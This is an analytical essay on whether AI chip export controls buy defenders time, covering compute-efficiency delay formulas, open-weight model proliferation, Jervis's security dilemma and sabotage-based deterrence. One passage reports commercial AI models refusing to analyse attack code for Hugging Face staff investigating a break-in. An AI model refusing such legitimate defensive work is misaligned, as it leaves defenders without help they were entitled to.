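Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with three groups, each spending a constant amount. Large investors push the frontier forward, secondary actors such as ordinary companies spend significant sums without trying to lead, and individuals and academics have small budgets. "Capability X" is any ability that a model gains once its performance passes some threshold. At the start, nobody can train a model that has it. After one round of efficiency gains the large investors can, after another the secondary actors can, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investors have moved on to more capable models. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing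 Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives a version in which the leader already has a more dangerous Capability Y when the secondary actor reaches X.

A capability can therefore spread without the leader losing its lead. Heim and Pilz call the adaptation buffer the "critical period", and they think governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. In the formula, an export control worsens f_h for one country, so that country gets fewer operations for the same money.

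Defenders may lose some of the critical period because they won't build defences against a capability until someone notices it. Although performance improves smoothly, a capability can appear abruptly, and developers may not discover it until many people have access to the model.

### Using the better model for defence

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to protect people from weaker ones, for instance by finding software flaws first. This strategy works less well for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. As leaders approach a ceiling, they gain less from further improvements (the performance effect), while others continue to gain access to existing capabilities (the access effect) and catch up. In computer security, though, a ceiling might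 favour defenders, because once owners had fixed the flaws already found, later models would find few more in the same code.

A compute lead is harder to turn into a defence against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. A very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, suggested that a few weeks of early access to Mythos might have been enough for software makers to patch the flaws it found, but that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take longer to put in place. Some biological models also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 language model took in the same year.

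Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make a similar point about weapons. Ukraine's armed forces run small models on Nvidia boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China has compiled a dataset for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie conclude that compute controls protect only against the most resource-intensive systems. Their examples are good evidence that chip controls will miss many military uses of AI, but weaker evidence about the defensive-lead argument's main concern, general models that find and exploit software flaws by themselves.

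A better model also gives the least protection against the rivals that export controls target. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to be largest over individuals and much smaller over authoritarian states, which can train models close to the frontier. Companies also may not build defences without government contracts. An automated defender might need permission to act inside sensitive networks, and protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

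### How many months a cut in compute buys

A short calculation turns a cut in compute into a delay. Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C operations today, and that better methods divide this requirement by g every year. After t years it is C/gᵗ. A developer who can afford B operations will therefore reach the capability after ln(C/B) ÷ ln g years. If export controls divide that developer's compute by k, the wait grows by

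delay = ln k ÷ ln g years.

The delay does not depend on C or B, so it is the same for an easy capability as for a hard one. This is the formula from the start of the report for turning a compute lead into a time lead, applied to one country with and without controls.

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that g was "maybe ~4x/year", but gave no calculation. At that rate, halving a rival's compute delays the rival by 6 months, and a tenfold cut by about 20 months. His guess seems to include cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

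Newer estimates of software progress are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho put it at around 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He added that his answer might change from day to day. At 10× a year, a tenfold cut in compute gives defenders 12 months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that the rate could be even higher. The institute's researchers study how governments could restrain AI development. The analysis tracked how the least training compute used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. After considering other evidence, the author expected a fall of about 20× over the following year,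 with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

This analysis measures catch-up, the rate at which an existing capability becomes cheaper. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers already know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is the right rate for the defensive-lead argument because defenders need to know when others will reach the leader's current capabilities.

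The method is fragile, since its estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from 2× to about 30,000× depending on the benchmark score. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and noted that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold in the next year, which the author also thought quite likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a slower range of 2× to 6× a year, taken from a 2024 study.

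The table shows how much the choice of g matters.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Source of the figure | Delay from halving compute | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 12 months | 40 months |
| 4× | Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 6 months | 20 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation, December 2025 | 2.8 months | 9 months |
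| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 2.1 months | 7 months |

By the same formula, a given lead requires a compute gap of g raised to the power of the lead in years. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would require a gap of 4 to 16 times if g is 4, or 10 to 100 times if g is 10. A lead of "years, not months" is therefore possible, but at current estimates of g it requires a nearly complete cut-off.

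Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the cut, partial leaks shorten it less than one might expect. If smuggling turned a tenfold cut into a fivefold one, the delay at g = 10 would fall from 12 months to about 8. For the same reason, each further tightening adds less delay. Going from a tenfold cut to a twentyfold one would add less than four months.

### Where the simple formula can mislead

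The formula applies to a rival whose compute changes only because of the controls. If the rival's compute is also growing, the delay is shorter, because the compute it has rises while the compute it needs falls. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the rival's compute grew at that rate and g were 10, a permanent tenfold cut would delay the rival by less than 9 months.

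Controls that slow the growth of a rival's compute, by contrast, cause a delay that keeps growing for as long as the controls hold. Suppose methods improve fourfold a year and controls hold the growth of the rival's compute to 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5. A model that needs 100 times today's effective compute would arrive about 7 months late, and one that needs 10,000 times would arrive about 14 months late. This growing delay is the better argument for controls on chipmaking machines, which limit how fast China can expand its own production.

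The formula also assumes that g stays the same when the rival has fewer chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports this assumption. It compares the compute used to develop past innovations with several hypothetical caps and concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests the opposite, because some methods save more compute at larger scale. Epoch AI cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. A country with fewer chips may therefore gain less from the same discovery, which would lengthen the delay. But these experiments were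 tiny, and applying their results to large models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

The assumption most favourable to controls is that the rival learns nothing from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods. Absorption closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In the paper's illustrative case, the follower starts six months behind, and absorption supplies 81% of its progress at first. Cutting the follower's chips would directly slow only the other 19%.

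The smaller share of progress that the follower doesn't borrow still matters a great deal, because the follower has less left to absorb from the leader as it catches up. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Gan chose his inputs to fit a scenario, so the exact figures mean little, but the comparison shows why a compute gap can matter even when the follower borrows most of its early progress.

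Distillation lets a follower learn more directly from the leader's models. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the compute the follower needed by a factor of three, the 12-month delay at g = 10 would shrink to about 6 months.

Chips limit how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how soon it can train one. A country that matches the leader's model a year later, with a tenth of the leader's chips, can run only about a tenth as many copies. Defenders in the leading country have a whole economy's software to check, so being able to run more copies could help them even after the other country has matched the model.

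### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

The access effect limits what any control can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains it by distinguishing policies that target the frontier, meaning whichever models are the best at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Training the best model takes more compute every year, so a government can keep track of it by watching the largest clusters. But the compute needed for a fixed capability falls every year, so the government would have to watch more and more people.

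Toner writes that AI often goes from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip in only a couple of years. She compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

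Amodei argues that falling costs are no reason to lift export controls, because developers spend whatever they save on training better models, so chips still determine who has the best ones. He is talking about the frontier and she is talking about fixed capabilities, so they can both be right. The defensive-lead argument depends on both points. It relies on chips to keep the leader in front, but many of the attacks defenders must prepare for require only a fixed level of ability. Controls can postpone the day when many people have that ability, and defenders have to be ready by then.

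Toner proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer rather than trying to prevent the spread of capabilities indefinitely. She favours lengthening the buffer through limited restrictions, which can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and through better forecasting, which can let defensive work start sooner and does not require chip controls. When she wrote, companies had begun to test how much their models helped people make biological weapons, and she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens.

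Some people reply to Toner that the frontier matters most, because a newer model can defend against attacks by older ones. She accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one element of a wider strategy. She also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment, though she presents these ideas as a non-expert's sketch. Most of these measures depend more on money and warning than on a better model. Once bought, for example, a stockpile of masks protects people whether the US leads China by two months or two years.

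She does not promise that the strategy will succeed. The buffer may be too short if several threats arrive within a few years or if infrastructure operators are very slow to change. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises a related objection. A year of superiority might justify the risks of racing if the leader used it to secure critical infrastructure, but not if rivals get the same dangerous capabilities months later and the race has created uncontrolled risks in the meantime.

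### Delaying a state and delaying criminals

Criminals do not need to train a frontier model if they can download, steal or distil one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Toner calls semiconductor controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but she thinks they can realistically limit how many developers build the largest clusters.

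States and criminals also get their AI models from different sources. According to an article in Just Security, an online forum on security law, a state such as China may already have strong closed models of its own, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones. A control that delays the Chinese government by a year could therefore delay a criminal gang by much more or much less, depending on which open models others release.

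Supporters of controls can reasonably reply that criminals who cannot train a frontier model have to wait for somebody to release one, and Chinese companies release some of the strongest. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. If a chip shortage had delayed K3's training by six months, everybody who planned to download it would have had to wait as well. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind closed ones, so a six-month delay would add substantially to the time defenders have to prepare.

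People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, far more than most individuals have access to. That barrier is unlikely to last, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

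Export controls delay criminals by as much as they delay the Chinese release only if that release would still come first even with the delay. Criminals can get a capability as soon as any model that has it is published or stolen, and Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. If an American company had published an equally capable model two months after K3 first appeared, a six-month delay in China would have delayed criminals by only two months. Controls also don't stop the release of models that already exist, since a Chinese developer can publish finished weights however few new chips it can buy.

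How much time defenders gain also depends on China's policy on open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Chinese support for open weights as partly a hedge against American restrictions on compute. If so, chip controls may delay each Chinese model while making China more eager to release it. But Beijing may change course. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. Such a ban would probably delay criminals more than any American chip rule. It would also weaken the supporters' reply, because slowing Chinese companies does little to slow criminals who could not get their models anyway.

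Some of the people waiting for an open model are defenders. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were investigating a break-in when commercial models refused to analyse the attack code. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on their own machines. Commey's model includes separate waiting times for attackers and defenders to find a substitute for a restricted model. If well-resourced attackers can find one faster than ordinary defenders, the restriction gives the attackers an advantage. It may still be worthwhile if it keeps the restricted model from large numbers of opportunists.

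Commey also counts a head start as useful only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. In his baseline case, attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders take six months on average and the model becomes public after a year, they have a 64% chance of being ready in time under his assumptions. Halving the rate at which attackers find substitutes raises the chance to 74%. Halving the time defenders need instead raises it to 80%. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real waiting times, but in this example a government would gain more by speeding up repairs than by slowing down attackers.

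## Whether a rival can tell a defensive lead from a military one

A government that gains time to repair its own software also gains time to plan attacks on others' software, and its rival has to decide which use to prepare for. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which explains why states that only want to keep what they have often arm against each other.

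### Jervis's theory

The security dilemma arises because states can rarely make themselves safer without threatening other states, the way a homeowner can by putting bars on the windows. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis calls this half correct, because Germany did aim its fleet at Britain, but the British often overlooked the fact that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British navy.

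The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which Jervis divides into the relative cost of attack and defence and the advantage of striking first. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can respond with a still smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If forces do better by striking first than by waiting, a crisis can become a war even if both states would rather avoid it.

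The other variable is whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those that let it attack. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, get a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban them. Diplomats argued between the world wars about whether the two kinds can be told apart. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that a blurred line could still have clear cases on both sides. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. He classes fortresses as defensive because they cannot move into another state's territory, and he thinks weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

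Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive forces look the same** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe; closest to most of history |
| **Defensive and offensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable: aggressors reveal themselves and have little chance of success |

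Leaders' beliefs can matter as much as the technology. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders thought attack had a big advantage, when trenches and machine guns in fact favored defense. He writes that they could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood their own weapons.

Later work suggests that a shift towards defence does not always help. In a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that an intermediate advantage for attack is worse for both states than a very large one, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large.

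### Which world AI chips belong to

AI chips belong in the top row of the table because they can be used for both repair and attack, and a foreign government sees only the purchases, the buildings, the electricity use and perhaps some test results. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial value, since its purpose must then be military. AI data centres have obvious commercial value, so a rival learns little about military plans from seeing one built.

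In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible facilities, but civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking closely at a country's military and economic secrets.

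Whether AI favours attack or defence is harder to say, because the answer differs by field. Attack probably has the advantage in biology, as Amodei's doubts about vaccination suggest. In a war between nuclear powers, deterrence may keep the advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the same collection, argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state, or a perfect defence against its missiles. He reasons that nobody could test such a plan realistically beforehand, and that the other side could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI could still protect itself from conquest.

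Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a lead to matter much more. If Beijing believes them, it will act as though attack has the advantage, even if Fearon has the better argument. A third contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike is technically impossible. AI compute could therefore belong in either half of the top row, depending partly on what governments believe about it.

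### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The balance in computer security may also change as models improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both put more effort into a conflict. They model a contest over software that contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker has the resources to find A of them and the defender D, with neither number above N. The two sides search independently, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then

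usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N.

Suppose the software has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker expects to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker expects to have 25. The number falls to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender's search still has many gaps, and later helps the defender as those gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in their model of a ground invasion.

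The pattern for software does not hold everywhere. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 20 in an attack of 100. Firing many more interceptors probably would not solve this, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms could eventually follow the software pattern, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but the two are far from certain of this.

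The software model's assumptions are also generous, because programmers keep writing new flaws and users can take months to install a repair. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that better automated tools would have an ambiguous effect at first, but would clearly favour defence if defenders ever found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

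In the model, denying chips to a rival seems to stop being worth much once the defender has fixed most of the flaws. At the start, when the defender has fixed 10 of the 100 flaws, a rival that finds ten more can expect nine of them to be usable. Once the defender has fixed 90, the same effort would give the rival only one.

### One flaw-finding model seen from both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider one attacker and one defender, but in practice each country is both. Suppose two countries run the same software with 100 flaws, and each has found and fixed 10 on its own machines. Their formula implies that each country could use roughly 9 of the flaws it found against the other.

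One country now builds a much larger cluster, runs a better model and finds 50 flaws. It repairs its own machines and doesn't attack anyone. Its rival can use only about 5 flaws against it, down from 9, but the first country knows of about 45 in the rival's machines, up from 9. The work that made the first country a little safer has also made its rival much less safe, even if the first country never wanted that.

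Export controls add to the effect. Suppose the rival could have found 30 flaws with free access to chips but finds only 10 without it. The controls reduce the number it can use against the leader from 15 to 5. They also increase the number the leader can use against it from 35 to 45, because the rival's defenders needed those chips too. The controls therefore make the leader safer partly by weakening the rival's defences, which a purely defensive measure would not do.

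The rival cannot observe any of these numbers. It may know roughly how many chips the leader has and that the leader's model is good at finding flaws. The list of flaws is stored in a data centre, and it looks the same whether the leader means to repair or exploit them.

### The case against trusting a defensive lead

Critics can accept that the leader is sincere and still say that its rival would be unwise to rely on that. The rival can't check the leader's intentions, and the leader's public statements don't help much. A country planning an attack would also say that its lead was for defence, and several prominent advocates have said that they want military superiority as well as time to build defences.

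Even if the rival knew the intentions of the leading country's present government, a later government could have different ones. Jervis writes that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". He applies this to a nuclear doctrine of the 1970s, arguing that the Soviet Union might have been satisfied that the current American government would not use its new options to expand, but had no guarantee about later governments. A lead in AI could last through several elections, and the purpose of US chip policy has already changed after one election.

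A cautious rival therefore has to plan for how the lead could be used. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the US would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The rival will also ask why a defender needs so large a lead. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference would make an American attack possible, so insisting on it suggested that the US wanted to keep that option. Neville Chamberlain reasoned the same way in 1939. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the extra weapons were for.

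Chamberlain was right about Germany, but Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look and so misread the other side's response as aggression. Beijing could make this mistake about an American lead, and Washington could then make it about Beijing's reaction. Chamberlain's question applies to the scenario in which Anthropic's proposed lead is still growing in 2028, after years of repairs.

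I think this criticism is correct about what a rival can know. Whether it is a good reason to give up the lead depends on whether the leader can change the rival's estimate, and on how the rival would behave otherwise.

### Acts that could show a defensive purpose

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, objects to treating the two countries as prisoners in separate cells who must each guess what the other will do. He argues that they meet repeatedly, watch each other's actions and build up reputations, so each can reward restraint. But repeated contact helps only with what each side can see, and Graylin also writes that neither government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's innovations before the company became prominent in January 2025. If Beijing could miss a Chinese company's progress, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to have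 a good view of each other's secret projects.

A leader could best show that it wants only defence by sharing its repairs. In the example above, suppose it publishes fixes for all 50 flaws and everyone installs them, including the rival. The leader is as safe as before, since the rival still has only 5 flaws to use, but it loses the 45 flaws it could have used against the rival. Sharing is better evidence than any promise because only a leader that wanted to attack would lose anything by it. This also fits Jervis's rule about surprise, since a secret flaw is useful to an attacker only while it stays secret, and a published repair cannot be used to attack anyone.

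The rival still can't tell whether the leader has published everything. If the leader released 40 fixes and kept 10 other flaws secret, it would have about 9 that the rival didn't know about, as many as before it built the larger cluster. The rival would see the same thing if the leader had found only 40 flaws and published fixes for them all. Sharing also does little for software that only the rival uses. The leader gains no safety from finding flaws in a Chinese military network, so searching for them would be strong evidence of hostile plans, but the rival wouldn't see the search.

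Giving defenders a new model first is weaker evidence of defensive intent, especially if the defenders are all at home or in allied countries. A state planning an attack would also want to protect its networks before the other side struck back. Jervis quotes the German foreign minister explaining in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, France could not march in, and the countries of central Europe would have to reconsider their foreign policies. Those fortifications could not move, but they freed Germany to act elsewhere. Cold War planners worried that missile defence could free a state to attack in the same way. Early access would be more reassuring if it included hospitals and power companies in the rival country, though the leader would then be giving its rival the capability it wanted to delay.

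Public limits on military use are easy to announce and easy to withdraw. A company's rule binds only that company, and a government can change it by contract or law. A statute is better evidence because repealing one takes time and happens in public, but outsiders still can't learn from it what intelligence agencies do in secret.

Armed forces adopt new models slowly, which may reassure a rival more than their promises do. Graylin writes that certifying a model for the most sensitive American defence networks can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that US forces planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. Outsiders can observe some of the testing and training that armed forces need before they use a model. This would give a rival the sort of warning that Jervis describes, though probably not of cyberattacks, which need far fewer people and no visible deployment.

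Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre or verify its location. That would show how much compute a country has and help confirm that it is keeping to a limit, but it would not show how the chips are used. To check that, inspectors would have to examine the models, the training data and the customers' work, and few governments or companies would allow a rival to do so.

Vaynman and Volpe propose changing the technology so that inspectors can identify military AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry verifiable watermarks, run on separate hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to avoid losing access to valuable markets or to charge governments more for compliant systems. In Jervis's terms, this would move AI from the top row of the table to the bottom one. I think this could work for a drone's targeting system,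 which a company sells to an army as a separate product. It would be much less effective for a general model that finds software flaws, because an intelligence service could use the unmarked civilian version.

### If the rival would arm anyway

Supporters of a lead may answer that none of this matters much because China will build powerful AI whatever the US does. If so, the US would lose its lead by holding back and gain nothing in return. The security dilemma is a theory about states that prefer the status quo, and trying to reassure a state that wants to expand is useless and may be dangerous.

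The claim that China would "arm anyway" has some support, since China's main chip programmes predate the American controls. But a programme that began for other reasons can still grow faster in response to them. Graylin believes that restrictions on chipmaking tools have both held Chinese firms back in the near term and clearly accelerated their work on replacements. The argument depends on how much extra effort a larger American lead causes and what China uses that effort for, which the claim leaves open.

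The claim also tends to leave out the option of mutual restraint. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia built one, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted some money. The memorandum therefore recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build, and it called the same kind of railway defensive or offensive depending on who owned it.

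Americans can make the same mistake by assuming that China will race regardless, as can Chinese officials who assume this about the US. Either side can avoid it without trusting the other, since an offer of mutual limits can include ways to detect cheating. But if verification fails and the rival is determined to expand, the supporters are right that giving up the lead would be a bad trade.

### A lead held by an accountable government

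Supporters also argue that a lead is less risky when a democracy holds it than when a dictatorship does. Courts, elections, legislators and journalists can limit what an elected government does with its power, and allies can object. Jervis gives some support to the idea of a coalition, observing that one dominant country has led most major campaigns of conquest, while coalitions of roughly equal states usually defend the existing order, partly because they would quarrel over the gains from attacking.

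The proposed coalition would be unequal, however, because American firms design most of its AI chips. An elected government answers to its own voters, who may care little about how it treats people in other countries. Elections also make its future intentions harder to predict, because the next government may have campaigned against its predecessor's commitments. An accountable government can therefore be the better holder of a lead without giving Beijing assurances it can rely on.

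The difference matters more to third countries. A small state in Asia may reasonably prefer an American lead to a Chinese one if it expects more freedom to disagree with Washington than with Beijing. That gives it a reason to support the coalition, but it won't stop China from preparing for the worst.

### Sabotage as a response to falling behind

Jervis's theory predicts that a state that feels threatened will respond, usually by acquiring more weapons. In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that a state losing the AI race would instead threaten to sabotage the leading state's AI projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

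Hendrycks and Khoja, like Aschenbrenner, think the only state with superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even nuclear powers. They argue that rivals could not trust such a state to hold back, so they would treat its project as a threat to their survival. The rivals would also have ways to stop it, because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most developers have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to seek sole control of superintelligence.

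Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would act before its rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to agree on a ladder of escalating steps, so that a warning or a minor disruption comes before an airstrike, and to discuss which activities would provoke a response. Their main candidate for such an activity is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Their case for expecting sabotage includes a sentence from Amodei's argument for export controls, about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, which they quote to show that companies are planning for an intelligence recursion.

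The prediction applies to an attempt at superintelligence, so it does not imply that China would attack every American data centre that is ahead of its own. China might not attack over a lead of a few months used to repair software. But a defensive project and an attempt at superintelligence would use the same chips, often in the same buildings, and a rival that could not tell them apart might sabotage the defensive one.

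AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states seeing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its inventors admit. A state that sees too little may fail to act in time, and one that misreads what it sees may attack a harmless project. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They add that poor visibility is a danger in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would encourage states to accept inspections. I find the point about inspections less convincing, since a state that lets inspectors in also shows saboteurs where to strike.

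The threat may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the scheme in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In their view, a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and other states would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This reply supports only the weaker claim that sabotage could slow a race. That may be true, but if a state went ahead despite the warnings, its rivals would have to choose between accepting its lead and starting a conflict.

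In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether any country could get so far ahead, given that the US and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could widen a small gap very quickly. If Wildeford is right, China has less reason for sabotage, but an American lead would also be worth less to people who want it for military superiority.

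According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the scheme requires each state to limit its own AI development as well as threaten its rival's. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying as far ahead as possible. A US government that met this requirement would have to cap its most advanced AI work, and could keep only the part of its lead below that cap.

Other researchers at RAND would rather reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. That recommendation conflicts with MAIM, under which states should avoid protecting their data centres in ways that others could see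 as a drastic escalation.

Jervis's work supports resilience. He describes the most dangerous nuclear world as one in which each side relies on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's vulnerable weapons, because whoever strikes first gains so much. Data centres that both sides leave open to sabotage would create a milder temptation to strike first. Protecting them would reduce that temptation, but would also make it harder to stop a country that really was trying to dominate the others.

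## Models of racing and the safety margin a lead provides

Alarming a rival might be worth it if the alternative is a closer race in which both sides skimp on safety. In early 2025, Amodei made that argument for a lead, more than a decade after researchers at Oxford had modelled the problem. Their model supports part of his claim, but in it the rival's hostility also makes the leader less safe. Holding a rival back can increase both the lead and the hostility.

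### Two years ahead, six months of caution

In his interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the US were two years ahead of China, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the US, a dilemma with "no options".

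A country can get ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected some acceleration to be necessary, but it uses up time needed for careful work. Export controls widen the gap without using up that time, providing "a larger buffer". He was not confident about this plan and said it "may be futile". Opponents of AI safety bills had argued that if America slowed itself down, China would jump ahead, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He thought a lead would let America pass safety laws without falling behind.

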